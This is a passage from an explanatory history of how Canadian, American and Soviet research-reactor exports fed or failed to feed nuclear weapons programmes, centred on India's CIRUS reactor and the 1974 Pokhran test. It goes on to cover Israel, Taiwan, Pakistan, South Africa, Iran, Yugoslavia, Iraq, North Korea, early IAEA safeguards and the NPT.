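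Canada was willing to supply a much larger reactor. The Colombo Plan, a development program that Commonwealth countries had launched in 1951, offered a way to pay for it. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the government's nuclear company, wanted a foothold in India, which had the most advanced nuclear program in the developing world. The two sides began talking in late 1954. The Canadians modeled the reactor on NRX, the heavy-water reactor at Chalk River that had made plutonium for American weapons. It would have a power of 40 megawatts, eight times that of the reactor Bhabha had described to Plowden.

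Canada and India signed their agreement on 28 April 1956. According to the summary in Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor, supervised its installation and trained the staff, while India provided the site, the labor and local materials. The project cost about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million, according to CCNR's *Past CANDU Sales* (1996), a critical history of Canadian reactor exports.

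### Two promises and no inspections

India promised in the agreement to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The agreement did not expressly rule out nuclear explosions, and Canada did not insist on inspections. Probe International (2002), a Canadian advocacy group, thinks Canada gave in to Indian pressure because it was eager for its first nuclear project in the developing world. Sarkar's account of AECL's motives supports this. Canada also had no international inspectors to call on, because governments were still negotiating the IAEA's statute. But it could have asked for inspection rights of its own, as the United States was already doing in its agreements on power reactors.

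Bhabha would have resisted. At the talks on the IAEA's statute in New York, he complained that the proposed safeguards would create "an infinite chain of control". If plutonium from an aided reactor fuelled a second reactor, inspectors could follow it there, and then follow the plutonium that the second reactor made. He also objected that the rules would bind only countries that needed the agency's help. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French delegate, partly agreed and compared controls to drugs that do harm in too large a dose. Bhabha was right that the rules were unequal, but inspectors had good reason to follow the plutonium, since a country that had to account only for the first batch could make bombs from the second.

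The United States started selling India heavy water before Canada signed the CIRUS agreement. In February 1955, when the National Security Council debated atomic power abroad, Strauss listed "the sale to India of heavy water" among the things the government had already done to carry out Eisenhower's speech. According to Sarkar, he had the AEC supply India without an agreement for cooperation, and he hoped the sale would lead to broader collaboration. India's objections to safeguards then became an obstacle, and Strauss warned Eisenhower that they might prevent an agreement with India and influence other countries.

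Accounts differ on where the first shipments of heavy water went. Sarkar writes that the AEC supplied 10 tons in 1955 and 20 tons in 1956 for ZERLINA, a research reactor India was building itself. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable, dates the American agreement to supply CIRUS to 1956. *Dateline New Delhi* (Foreign Policy, 1986) reports that, according to American export records, 19 tons were in CIRUS when it started up. The water that Strauss praised may therefore have been for a reactor other than CIRUS, or India may have moved it, since heavy water is reusable.

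The contract for CIRUS limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". *Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test* (Cline, 1972), a memorandum from the State Department's intelligence bureau, notes that neither the American nor the Canadian agreement provided for inspection or verification. India could therefore use the plutonium in experiments on explosives as long as it kept them secret.

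### The reprocessing plant at Trombay

CIRUS first sustained a chain reaction in July 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay. It did not reach full power until about 1963, which is probably why some accounts give a later starting date. India still needed a reprocessing plant for its used fuel.

In 1959 Bhabha bought designs for a reprocessing plant from Vitro International, part of an American company whose predecessor had worked on reprocessing for the Manhattan Project. Vitro had recently helped build the newest reprocessing plant at Hanford, which used a method called PUREX. In this method, operators dissolve used fuel in acid and extract the uranium and plutonium with a solvent. The American architect Edward Durell Stone, who had designed the US embassy in New Delhi, introduced Bhabha to the company and then designed the front of the Indian plant.

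Indian engineers built the plant, with a capacity of about 30 tons of fuel a year, between 1961 and 1964. Bhabha said at its opening that Indian scientists and engineers had designed and built it entirely themselves. Paul Leventhal, who investigated the matter as a Senate staff member, says in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (2005) that a secret consortium of American and European companies supplied it. Sarkar describes a legal purchase of blueprints that worried nobody at the time. Sarkar's account is more specific, and Leventhal named no companies in his talk, but both contradict Bhabha's claim about the design.

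Because India had built the plant itself, it counted as "indigenous" and no supplier could demand safeguards on it. India also had no agreement for cooperation with the United States when it bought the designs, so the usual American condition on reprocessing did not apply.

Bhabha had a civilian reason for wanting plutonium. At the second UN conference in Geneva in 1958, he presented a plan for three generations of reactors. The first would burn natural uranium and make plutonium, the second would burn that plutonium and breed more fuel, and the third would run on India's thorium. The plan was serious, and India later put CIRUS plutonium into an experimental breeder reactor. In 1964, however, no breeder was ready for the plutonium.

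According to IBTimes UK, a State Department report found that the operators at Trombay were changing the fuel in CIRUS as often as every six months, and concluded that India could begin developing nuclear weapons if it chose. Fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time builds up plutonium-240, which complicates bomb design. Operators who want plutonium for weapons therefore remove the fuel early, although they may also have other reasons for changing it.

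### From the Chinese bomb to the Indian decision

American officials had worried for years about how India would react to a Chinese bomb. According to Sarkar, George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed in September 1961 that the United States help India test a nuclear device. The following year, China defeated India in a border war. Probe International argues that the defeat hurt India's pride more than its security, and that people who had opposed the bomb on moral grounds began to call for one. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, the year the Trombay plant was finished.

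India did not follow with its own test for almost ten years. Recently declassified papers show Indian strategists worrying about China's continuing tests, according to The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'*. But Joshi quotes an April 1970 assessment from the prime minister's office, which warned that Pakistan would see an Indian bomb as "directed solely against them".

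India's suppliers grew suspicious. In June 1968 Canadian inspectors visited CIRUS and found data suggesting that India might be working toward a nuclear device, according to Firstpost. Around September 1970 India stopped releasing plutonium production figures. That October the State Department told India that it would not regard a nuclear explosion with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi a similar warning in person. India did not accept either country's interpretation.

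In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan in the war that created Bangladesh. President Richard Nixon had favored Pakistan, and his adviser Henry Kissinger had secretly visited China that summer, which suggested that India could not count on American help in a crisis with Beijing. George Perkovich, a historian of the Indian program, conjectures that support for building a device had solidified by late 1971. By his account, concentrated work began in the spring of 1972 and Gandhi approved final preparations that September. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, gives this chronology.

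By then India had plenty of plutonium. Cline's bureau estimated in February 1972 that CIRUS might have made as much as 70 kilograms and that India had probably separated 50 to 60. The separated amount is six or seven of the IAEA's significant quantities. Cline thought that India might already have assembled a device but that a test could be several years away.

American intelligence agencies gave little attention to a possible Indian test after that. In August 1972 they put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even", and from October they reported less on the subject. In the spring of 1973 John Pinajian, the AEC's scientific representative in India, grew suspicious when Indian officials kept him out of the Trombay research center, where he had permission to run an experiment. In January 1974 the American embassy judged an early test less likely than in previous years.

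### Could an explosion be peaceful?

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. CCNR gives its yield as 12 kilotons, a little less than the Hiroshima bomb's. The Indian government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

India argued on legal grounds that it had promised peaceful use, and that neither supplier had excluded explosions for peaceful ends. The United States had itself explored such explosions since 1957 through Project Plowshare, for digging harbors and extracting natural gas. Cline had admitted in 1972 that the wording of the agreements did not specifically rule them out. The agreement for the American power reactors at Tarapur gave the United States inspection rights and banned any military use, but it did not mention peaceful explosions either. Inspections of CIRUS would therefore not have settled what "peaceful" meant.

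The United States answered that nobody can tell a peaceful nuclear device from a weapon. A device that can move earth can also destroy a city, and a government that has tested one knows that its design works. The American argument is better, because India's reading would have let a country openly develop a bomb while keeping its promise. Cirincione (2006), in *Oh Canada!*, says that India "cheated" and has since admitted testing a weapon design.

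But India had not hidden its position. In his cable on the day of the test, Schneider reviewed what Indian officials had said about peaceful explosions and found no "dissimulation". They had openly said they were studying the subject. The suppliers had known since 1970 that India disagreed with them but kept helping its civilian program. Canadian engineers were still working on a second power reactor in Rajasthan when the device went off.

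Canada suspended nuclear cooperation four days after the test and ended it on 18 May 1976, after two years of failed negotiations. The United States did not cut off its nuclear exports.

### What Washington told Congress

Leventhal recalled that an AEC official telephoned him on the day of the test and said the United States had "absolutely nothing to do with it". The official said Canada had supplied the reactor, so the problem was Canada's. Leventhal was drafting legislation to break up the AEC and had begun looking into nuclear exports, so the AEC had reason to reassure him.

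He was recalling the conversation 31 years later, as a campaigner against nuclear exports to India. The AEC official may not have known about the heavy water, but documents show that the State Department did on the day itself. Schneider's cable mentions it and says that the United States would "have a problem" with India if the plutonium came from CIRUS. The department's intelligence bureau also sent Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, an account of how the United States and Canada had inadvertently helped India make the plutonium.

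In 1976 a Senate committee uncovered the sale and confronted the State Department. According to Leventhal, the department answered that the American heavy water had leaked out at 10 percent a year and was all gone within ten years, before India made the plutonium for the test. The arithmetic does not work if India topped up the reactor with its own heavy water. Each year's leak would then take a tenth of a mixture, so after ten years about 35 percent of the American water would still be there:

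0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The 10 percent figure was also wrong. Canada told the committee that CIRUS lost less than 1 percent of its water a year, which would leave more than 90 percent after ten years. The reactor's designers had expected a loss of 0.3 percent a year. At that rate, about 96 percent of the original water would still have been in the reactor when India tested its device.

The department also argued that nobody could conclusively trace the plutonium, because India had "commingled" American and Indian heavy water. Yet it conceded that CIRUS had started with only American heavy water, and that some of it must still have been there when the reactor made the plutonium for the test. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987), an article in the American Journal of International Law, argues that the United States therefore kept a claim to the peaceful use of most CIRUS plutonium, in proportion to its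 share of the heavy water. Leventhal thought even this too generous to India, because he regarded the original promises as covering the whole reactor, no matter how much heavy water India replaced.

Cirincione writes that the United States supplied half of the reactor's first uranium fuel, but the 1956 agreement provided for fuel from Canada or India. The best-documented American contributions to the 1974 test are the heavy water and the Vitro designs.

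### Would India have built a bomb anyway?

India could probably have replaced the American heavy water fairly soon. It began producing its own in 1962, and its Nangal plant later made 10 to 12 tons a year. If Nangal had produced that much from the start, India could have filled CIRUS by about 1964, only about a year after the reactor reached full power.

Replacing the reactor would have been harder, but India did not need one that large for a single test. The 5-megawatt reactor Bhabha wanted in 1954 would have made about 1.5 kilograms of plutonium in a 300-day year, by the usual estimate for natural uranium. If it had started in 1960, it could have made about 20 kilograms by 1974, enough for two devices. France and Norway had built small heavy-water reactors by 1951. The larger reactor Canada supplied therefore probably mattered more for the size of India's later stockpile than for whether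 India could test at all.

France was the most likely alternative supplier. It had heavy-water experience, and Goldschmidt knew Bhabha well. Both men opposed some of the IAEA's controls. Britain had helped with Apsara but had shown little interest in supplying a heavy-water reactor.

India's own construction record, however, suggests that foreign help mattered. Indian engineers took about fifteen years to build each of two power reactors at Madras from the Canadian design, and Dhruva, their larger successor to CIRUS, did not start up until 1985. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* even claims that nothing in the Indian program was truly indigenous, because almost every essential plant was imported, copied from an import or built to a foreign design. India could have managed without any single supplier, but if all of them had refused, it would probably not have had enough plutonium until the 1980s.

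Stricter terms might also have worked. In the 1960s India accepted inspections at Tarapur and Rajasthan because it wanted power reactors and could not get them otherwise. But in 1976 it accepted an expensive delay at Rajasthan rather than promise Canada that it would use its other facilities peacefully, and in the early 1980s it left a finished reactor at Madras idle for two years rather than agree to conditions on imported heavy water. In 1956, with France as a possible supplier, Bhabha might have turned Canada down if its terms had been stricter.

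Access to plutonium does not explain when India tested, because India could have started on a bomb in 1964 but did not approve final preparations until 1972. China's bomb gave India a reason to keep open the option of building one, and the 1971 war probably strengthened the case for going ahead. Joshi notes that India had no military need for a bomb against Pakistan, which was weaker in conventional forces. American analysts in 1972 thought the strongest motives were international prestige, a wish to overawe neighbors and popularity at home. Gandhi may also have known that Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had decided early that year to pursue a weapon. CIRUS did not create these motives, but it let Gandhi act on them within two years instead of first spending a decade on a reactor.

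### CIRUS after 1974

CIRUS continued to make plutonium for India's weapons and was the program's main source until the Dhruva reactor took over in the mid-1980s. Jeffrey Lewis's blog post *CIRUS* (Arms Control Wonk, 2005) cites an estimate by Leonard Spector, an American nonproliferation analyst, that a quarter to a third of India's military plutonium came from CIRUS. Lewis cautions that such estimates are tricky.

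The old promises came up again in 2005, when the United States and India negotiated a deal to resume civilian nuclear trade. India had to divide its facilities into civilian ones, which the IAEA would inspect, and military ones. Spector argued that listing CIRUS as military would be "thumbing its nose at Canada". Leventhal wanted India to place all CIRUS plutonium under safeguards or, if much of it was already in warheads, an equal amount of plutonium from Dhruva. Lewis thought the argument about the broken promise mattered less than the chance to limit India's future production.

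India agreed to close the reactor instead, as part of the arrangements that led to its 2008 exemption from international export rules. The government told parliament in December 2009 that CIRUS was nearing the end of its useful life, and operators shut it down on 31 December 2010. The closure is still a political issue. Lokmat Times' *Congress shut down CIRUS reactor in 2010 under US pressure* (2026) reports that Nishikant Dubey, a member of parliament from the ruling party, credited the reactor to Canada and claimed that the previous government had given in to Washington.

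## Reactors in Israel, Pakistan, Iran, South Africa, Taiwan and Yugoslavia

Israel, Pakistan, Iran, South Africa, Taiwan and Yugoslavia all received research reactors from the United States, and each worked on nuclear weapons at some point, although Iran denies it. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa built bombs. None of the three is known to have used plutonium or uranium from its American reactor in a bomb.

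The American reactors mostly helped weapons programs indirectly, by training staff or giving a government a civilian reason for other work, whereas CIRUS made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The table lists the main reactors and adds Iraq and North Korea, which got their reactors from the Soviet Union.

| Country | Reactor, supplier, start-up | Type and power | Inspections | Source of weapons material |
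|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Soreq, United States, 1960 | pool, 5 MW | IAEA, from the mid-1960s | not this reactor |
| Israel | Dimona, France, early 1960s | heavy water, 26 MW as declared | American visits only, 1961–69 | plutonium from this reactor |
| Taiwan | Taiwan Research Reactor, Canada, 1973 | heavy water, 40 MW | IAEA | plutonium from this reactor (planned; no bomb) |
| Pakistan | PARR-1, United States, 1965 | pool, 5 MW | IAEA | uranium enriched at home, later plutonium from other reactors |
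| South Africa | SAFARI-1, United States, 1965 | pool, up to 20 MW | IAEA | uranium enriched at home |
| Iran | Tehran, United States, 1967 | pool, 5 MW | IAEA | uranium enriched at home (no bomb) |
| Yugoslavia | Vinča, Soviet Union, 1959 | heavy water, 6.5 MW | IAEA | plutonium (planned; no bomb) |
| Yugoslavia | Ljubljana, United States, 1966 | pool, 0.25 MW | IAEA | not this reactor |
| Iraq | Tuwaitha, Soviet Union, 1967 | pool, 2 MW, later 5 | IAEA | uranium enriched at home; in 1990, reactor fuel (no bomb) |
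| North Korea | Yongbyon, Soviet Union, 1965 | pool, 2 MW, later 8 | IAEA from 1977, with long gaps | plutonium from a second, home-built reactor |

### Israel's two reactors

In July 1955 Israel became the second country to sign an agreement for cooperation with the United States. Ernst Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, wanted more than a training reactor. In July 1956 he asked the U.S. AEC for help with a "real reactor" of 10 megawatts that would run on natural uranium, and for 10 tons of heavy water, according to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015). By the usual estimate, such a reactor would make about 3 kilograms of plutonium a year.

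That September, the AEC answered that Israel would first have to sign a power-reactor agreement with stricter inspections, because the reactor could produce plutonium. Israel dropped the request. In those same two years, the United States sold India heavy water and required only a promise in return. American officials knew how to set proper conditions in 1956 but did not apply them to everyone.

Israel then found a supplier that asked for less. In 1955, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion had ordered a secret study of how to build a program that could produce nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, a 32-year-old defense official who wanted to buy as complete a package as possible from abroad. In October 1957, France signed a secret agreement to help build a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. In June 1959, Norway secretly agreed to sell heavy water for the reactor through Britain.

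A report on an American visit to Dimona, published by the National Security Archive, gives the reactor's design power as 26 megawatts. Its operators admitted they could run it 15 to 20 percent higher, and the visitors thought fairly simple changes would allow still higher power. Running at 26 megawatts for 300 days a year, the reactor would make nearly 8 kilograms of plutonium annually, about one significant quantity. At 30 megawatts it would make 9 kilograms.

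The American reactor at Soreq was far less useful for weapons. American Machine and Foundry began building it in January 1958, and it first sustained a chain reaction in June 1960. Cohen and Burr put the power of the reactor Israel ordered at 1 megawatt, while NTI's *Soreq Nuclear Research Center* puts the existing reactor's at 5. NTI says it runs six hours a day, two days a week, forty weeks a year, which is twenty full days a year. Running that long at 5 megawatts, it would make about 100 grams of plutonium a year even with natural uranium fuel, and it makes much less with its 93 percent enriched fuel.

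Soreq helped Israel hide Dimona. Cohen and Burr argue that by 1958 Israeli planners wanted the small American package mostly as camouflage. That April, Bergmann told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor, and American intelligence assumed he meant Soreq. A later inquiry counted this among the missed clues. Cohen and Burr think the United States might have pressed France and Norway to stop if it had found Dimona a year or two earlier. Soreq was only part of the reason for the mistake, because the analysts had also believed Bergmann when he played down French help.

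The United States discovered the project in the second half of 1960. During a helicopter flight that September, an Israeli official told the American ambassador that the building site was a textile plant. The United States inspected Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes how the staff spent weeks before each visit preparing to hide a six-story underground reprocessing plant of French design. Israel finished the plant by 1965 and used it to make weapons-grade plutonium by 1966. In April 1967 American inspectors reported that no such plant existed or was under construction. About a month later, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices.

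*Israel's Nuclear Inventory* (2020), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, notes that the IAEA has never inspected Dimona. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. NTI cites a declassified Pentagon study that reportedly places weapons design at the Soreq research center. If that is correct, some people there may have worked on both civilian and military projects, but it would not mean that the American reactor supplied bomb material. Israel still obtained plutonium, though the American conditions of 1956 kept the United States from supplying it.

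### Taiwan's Canadian reactor

Canada sold Taiwan a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor that was nearly identical to CIRUS; both were modeled on NRX. Taiwan's reactor started up in 1973 and, unlike CIRUS, was open to IAEA inspectors. Canada had lost most of its influence over the project by then, because in 1970 it recognized the communist government in Beijing and broke off relations with Taiwan.

The United States supplied Taiwan with a small pool reactor in 1961 and later with power reactors and their fuel. In the mid-1970s American officials learned that the institute running Taiwan's Canadian-supplied reactor was also working on reprocessing. Taiwan promised in September 1976 to stop, and in 1977 the United States pressed it to dismantle the equipment and temporarily shut down the reactor. But the weapons program continued, and in January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director,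 who had been informing the CIA for years, left for the United States with evidence of it. Within weeks the United States made Taiwan close the reactor permanently.

Taiwan gave in partly because its power stations depended on American fuel, so nuclear trade did give the United States leverage. But Taiwan also relied on American weapons and on American support against China. That leverage was probably more important, and it didn't depend on nuclear trade. The first round of pressure failed to end Taiwan's weapons project, and the second succeeded largely because of information from a spy.

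### Enrichment in Pakistan and South Africa

Pakistan could have followed India's route. Its atomic energy commission wanted a reactor like Canada's NRX, for about $7 million, but government planners gave priority to a hydroelectric dam. Pakistan settled for a 5-megawatt pool reactor from American Machine and Foundry, which started up near Islamabad in December 1965. It used highly enriched American fuel and was subject to inspection. A reactor of that size makes too little plutonium for a weapons program.

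Pakistan used highly enriched uranium instead of plutonium in its first bombs. It made the uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall. The designs came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who copied them while working for a Dutch firm in the European enrichment industry and took them home in 1975. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, writes that Khan's career as a spy would have ended almost at once if his Dutch employers had followed their own basic security rules. Khan learned about centrifuges in a commercial industry whose methods the AEC had always kept out of Atoms for Peace.

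The American program did train Munir Ahmad Khan, who was not related to the metallurgist. He studied at the Argonne reactor school in 1957 and led Pakistan's atomic energy commission from 1972 to 1991. The commission worked on the design of the bomb and on a separate plutonium program. Khan was one of thousands of trainees, so his case is weak evidence about the others.

Pakistan converted the American reactor to low-enriched fuel in 1991. The United States tried to recover the old highly enriched fuel in 2009, but Pakistan kept the fuel, which remained under IAEA inspection.

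South Africa's American reactor, SAFARI-1, was larger. It started up in 1965 and reached 20 megawatts in 1968. It too was under inspection and used highly enriched American fuel, which yielded little plutonium despite the reactor's power.

South Africa had plenty of uranium ore and developed its own enrichment method, which swirls uranium gas through tubes at high speed. In 1975 the United States suspended fuel exports to protest South Africa's construction of an enrichment plant and signs of a weapons program. The operators cut the SAFARI-1 reactor's power to 5 megawatts and ran it for fewer hours. By 1979 the new plant was producing 45 percent enriched uranium for the reactor, and the first fuel made from it was ready in 1981. The plant also enriched uranium for South Africa's bombs. The government completed six and dismantled them around 1990, and SAFARI-1 later ran on uranium recovered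 from them.

In South Africa, material went from the bombs to the reactor, and there is no evidence that any went the other way. The embargo gave the government a civilian reason to make highly enriched uranium, and it came too late to prevent enrichment because the plant was already under construction.

American training probably mattered more than the fuel. In 1976 A.J.A. Roux, the head of South Africa's atomic energy board, credited much of its progress to early American training and assistance. He had a reason to be generous because he wanted the fuel shipments to resume, but South African scientists had spent years in American laboratories. Many of them did ordinary reactor research, and the United States did not teach the enrichment process.

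### The Tehran reactor and 20 percent fuel

The United States supplied the Tehran reactor under the Shah, and it started up in 1967 on highly enriched fuel. After the 1979 revolution the Americans stopped supplying fuel. Argentina redesigned the core for fuel just under 20 percent enriched and delivered about 115 kilograms of uranium in 1993.

Between 1988 and 1993 Iranian chemists also irradiated uranium in the reactor and separated tiny amounts of plutonium from it. They did not report the experiments to the IAEA, which learned of them in 2003. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but the chemists had used the American-supplied reactor for work that a weapons program would need. Iran's main effort was enrichment, using centrifuge designs it bought from Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network.

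In 2009 Iran told the IAEA that the reactor was running out of fuel. The United States, France and Russia proposed that Iran send abroad about 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium, most of its stock, and get finished reactor fuel in return. The deal fell through, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent itself.

This worried other governments because a country with a stock of 20 percent uranium has already done most of the work of making bomb material. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove 965 of the other atoms to reach 20 percent (7 out of 35), then only 27 more to make bomb material of about 90 percent (7 out of 8).

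Iran had a real civilian need for 20 percent uranium, because the reactor makes isotopes for hospitals. But the need was small, and the 115 kilograms Argentina supplied had lasted more than fifteen years. By early 2014 Iran had made gas at this enrichment containing about 300 kilograms of uranium, far more than the reactor could use soon.

Under the 2015 agreement Iran stopped enriching above 3.67 percent, and the other parties were to help it obtain fuel for the Tehran reactor from abroad. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran resumed 20 percent enrichment in January 2021, and that April it began enriching to 60 percent, a level none of its reactors used. After that, the Tehran reactor was no longer central to the dispute.

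In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and its inspectors could not verify where the material was in the months that followed. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies* describes Iran's nuclear facilities as disabled by military action in 2025 and 2026, but disabling them does not remove the uranium already enriched.

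The Tehran reactor gave Iran some laboratory experience and, from 2010, a plausible justification for enriching uranium to 20 percent. Iran's centrifuges and uranium came from elsewhere. Its later move to 60 percent suggests that its enrichment decisions did not depend on having a reactor to justify them.

### Yugoslavia and the scientists who left

Yugoslavia received more help than most of these countries and got little from it. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, wanted an atomic bomb from early on. *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* (Potter, Miljanic and Slaus, 2000) quotes one of his closest aides, Edvard Kardelj, telling a physicist in January 1950, "We must have the atomic bomb." Djuro Miljanic and Ivo Slaus had worked in the Yugoslav nuclear program, and William Potter is an American specialist on the spread of nuclear weapons.

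Both sides in the Cold War courted Yugoslavia. The Soviet Union built a 6.5-megawatt heavy-water reactor at Vinča, near Belgrade, and let Yugoslavia own the fuel outright. In 1960 the United States offered a 250-kilowatt reactor and $150,000 in equipment for a laboratory that could extract plutonium on an experimental scale. Norway taught Yugoslav chemists how to reprocess spent fuel and in 1962 delivered blueprints for a reprocessing plant, which Yugoslavia never built. By 1966 the staff at Vinča had separated their first small quantities of plutonium.

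Hymans describes the Vinča reactor as fueled with natural uranium, which would have yielded about 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Potter and colleagues write that it could also use 80 percent enriched uranium, and that in 2000 Vinča still held 48.2 kilograms of Soviet weapons-grade fuel. At 80 percent enrichment, that fuel would contain about 39 kilograms of uranium-235, or one and a half significant quantities. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the program to clear the site ended in 2010.

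Hymans argues that foreign help weakened the weapons project. He borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that unhappy members of an organization can stay loyal, complain or leave. Scientists with contacts abroad can leave more easily because they can find jobs there. They can also complain more safely, because a government hesitates to punish someone with famous foreign friends. They also lose more by staying loyal to a secret bomb project, since they cannot publish the work.

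Research based on interviews and archives has traced what happened to the people in Yugoslavia's nuclear program. In the 1950s Yugoslavia sent 440 scientists abroad for training. Most came back, but several of the most talented stayed in the West. By 1961 six of the seven men who had led the three main institutes had resigned, and four had left the country. Ivan Supek, who founded the institute in Zagreb, stayed and resisted. He steered his staff toward theoretical physics and used his international reputation to make himself hard to remove.

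Dragoslav Popović's career included both what might look like careless sharing and later work on nuclear safeguards. While working in Norway, he published a measurement of how readily uranium-235 fissions, which the nuclear powers had kept secret, and he returned to Vinča with valuable skills. In 1961 he became the IAEA's director of safeguards, and he helped persuade Yugoslavia to accept inspections.

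Yugoslavia's nuclear program was in poor shape when Tito ordered a new bomb project in June 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test. A French delegation had found in 1968 that a fifth of Vinča's scientific staff was working abroad. Slaus, who attended the 1974 meeting as acting director of the Zagreb institute, thought the order was either megalomania or a bluff. The project never came close to producing a bomb, and the government ended it in July 1987.

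Hymans concedes that bad management was the main reason for the failure, and he does not claim that Yugoslavia would have built a bomb without foreign help. Other causes also weaken his argument. In 1961 an order from the top, apparently from Tito, stopped planning for a reactor to make bomb-grade plutonium. The largest wave of scientists left after the government opened the borders around 1965 and halved nuclear funding in 1966. Many of them would probably have left the shrinking program even without the foreign contacts who helped them find scientific work.

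Potter and colleagues also show that the program kept some useful skills. In the 1980s Yugoslav engineers worked on the explosives for an implosion bomb, on a neutron source to start the chain reaction and on a plutonium production reactor, partly under cover of civilian research. Chemists who had spent years in Norway had given Vinča its reprocessing laboratory. Foreign aid therefore created skills but also made them easier to lose, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

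Hymans's account fits Yugoslavia better than India, where a large scientific community could lose people and still benefit from training abroad. He suspects Yugoslavia is the more typical developing country but says only more case studies could settle the question. Taiwan gives his account some support, because Chang had earned his doctorate in the United States before he exposed the weapons program. But Chang was a recruited informant, and few programs lose a deputy director that way.

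### Soviet reactors in Iraq and North Korea

The United States had intended Iraq to be a partner. The Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance, ran a nuclear training center there, but after the 1958 revolution the center moved to Tehran and Iraq turned to the Soviet Union. The Soviets supplied a 2-megawatt pool reactor, which started up at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, in 1967. France later sold Iraq a larger reactor, Osirak, and Israel bombed it in 1981 before it could start.

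Iraq then tried to enrich its own uranium in secret, mainly with electromagnets. American engineers had used this method in the 1940s, and the AEC had declassified much of their work, so Iraq benefited from American openness even though it had no American reactor.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its Soviet and French reactor fuel, which the IAEA was inspecting. American bombing stopped the work in January 1991, before Iraq had finished. This is the clearest known attempt to build a bomb by seizing inspected civilian fuel. The United States had exported the same kind of fuel in larger quantities, so luck and politics may explain the lack of a similar attempt with American fuel as much as better export terms do.

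The Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists at Dubna, near Moscow, and supplied North Korea with a similar 2-megawatt reactor, which started up at Yongbyon in 1965. The World Nuclear Association writes that North Korea made its weapons-grade plutonium in a research reactor. This was a second reactor at Yongbyon, which North Korea built itself and started up in 1986. North Korea used its plutonium program to prepare for the first of its six nuclear tests, in 2006.

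North Korea's second reactor burned natural uranium in graphite, like Britain's early Calder Hall power station, whose design was largely public. The reprocessing plant beside it resembled the European pilot plant at Mol, Belgium, which the United States had agreed to advise on in 1958. North Korea had Soviet training, but it made its plutonium by copying Western civilian plants that it had never bought.

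## Safeguards and the stricter export rules after 1974

The United States began exporting research reactors before any international body had written general rules for inspecting them. Governments added most of the controls later, often after a country had found a way around the earlier ones.

### The IAEA and its first inspection rules

Twelve governments negotiated the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which took effect on 29 July 1957. It required the agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help did not serve a military purpose. These two tasks can conflict, because an agency that wants countries to accept its experts and equipment has a reason not to offend them with demanding inspections.

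The inspectors had strong formal powers, but only over projects that the agency supplied or that governments asked it to inspect. In those projects they could examine designs, demand records and visit at any time, and the agency's board could report a violation to the Security Council. The fuel bank that Eisenhower proposed in 1953 never became a major supplier, so at first there was little to inspect. The agency's first case, in 1959, involved three tons of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor.

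The board adopted its first general inspection rules in January 1961. They covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, which included nearly every research reactor but no large power station. The board extended them to bigger reactors in 1964, rewrote them in 1965, and added reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. Ozga writes that officials knew their compromises would weaken control but thought an imperfect system was better than none.

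The United States gave the IAEA much of its early work. In 1962, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the United States authorized the agency to carry out the inspections in existing and future US bilateral agreements. The AEC, which had doubted it could recruit inspectors for the whole world, no longer had to.

Inspectors could still check only the reactor or fuel that a supplier had sold under safeguards, and the plutonium made from it. A government could therefore accept inspections at an imported reactor and build an uninspected one beside it. India did much the same in the 1960s, when it accepted inspections at its Tarapur power station but not at the Trombay reprocessing plant.

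### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members give up nuclear weapons and all other nuclear explosives, including the "peaceful" kind that India later claimed to have tested. They also accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

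In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to share equipment, materials and information as fully as possible. Under Article VI, members promise to negotiate toward nuclear disarmament. An NPT member without nuclear weapons promises not to make them at all, whereas a government that signed an American agreement for cooperation in 1955 promised only not to make them with what it received.

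Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, which can supply both reactor fuel and bomb material. Countries that want such plants regard them as part of their right under the article. The United States has tried to persuade its customers to give up these plants by contract.

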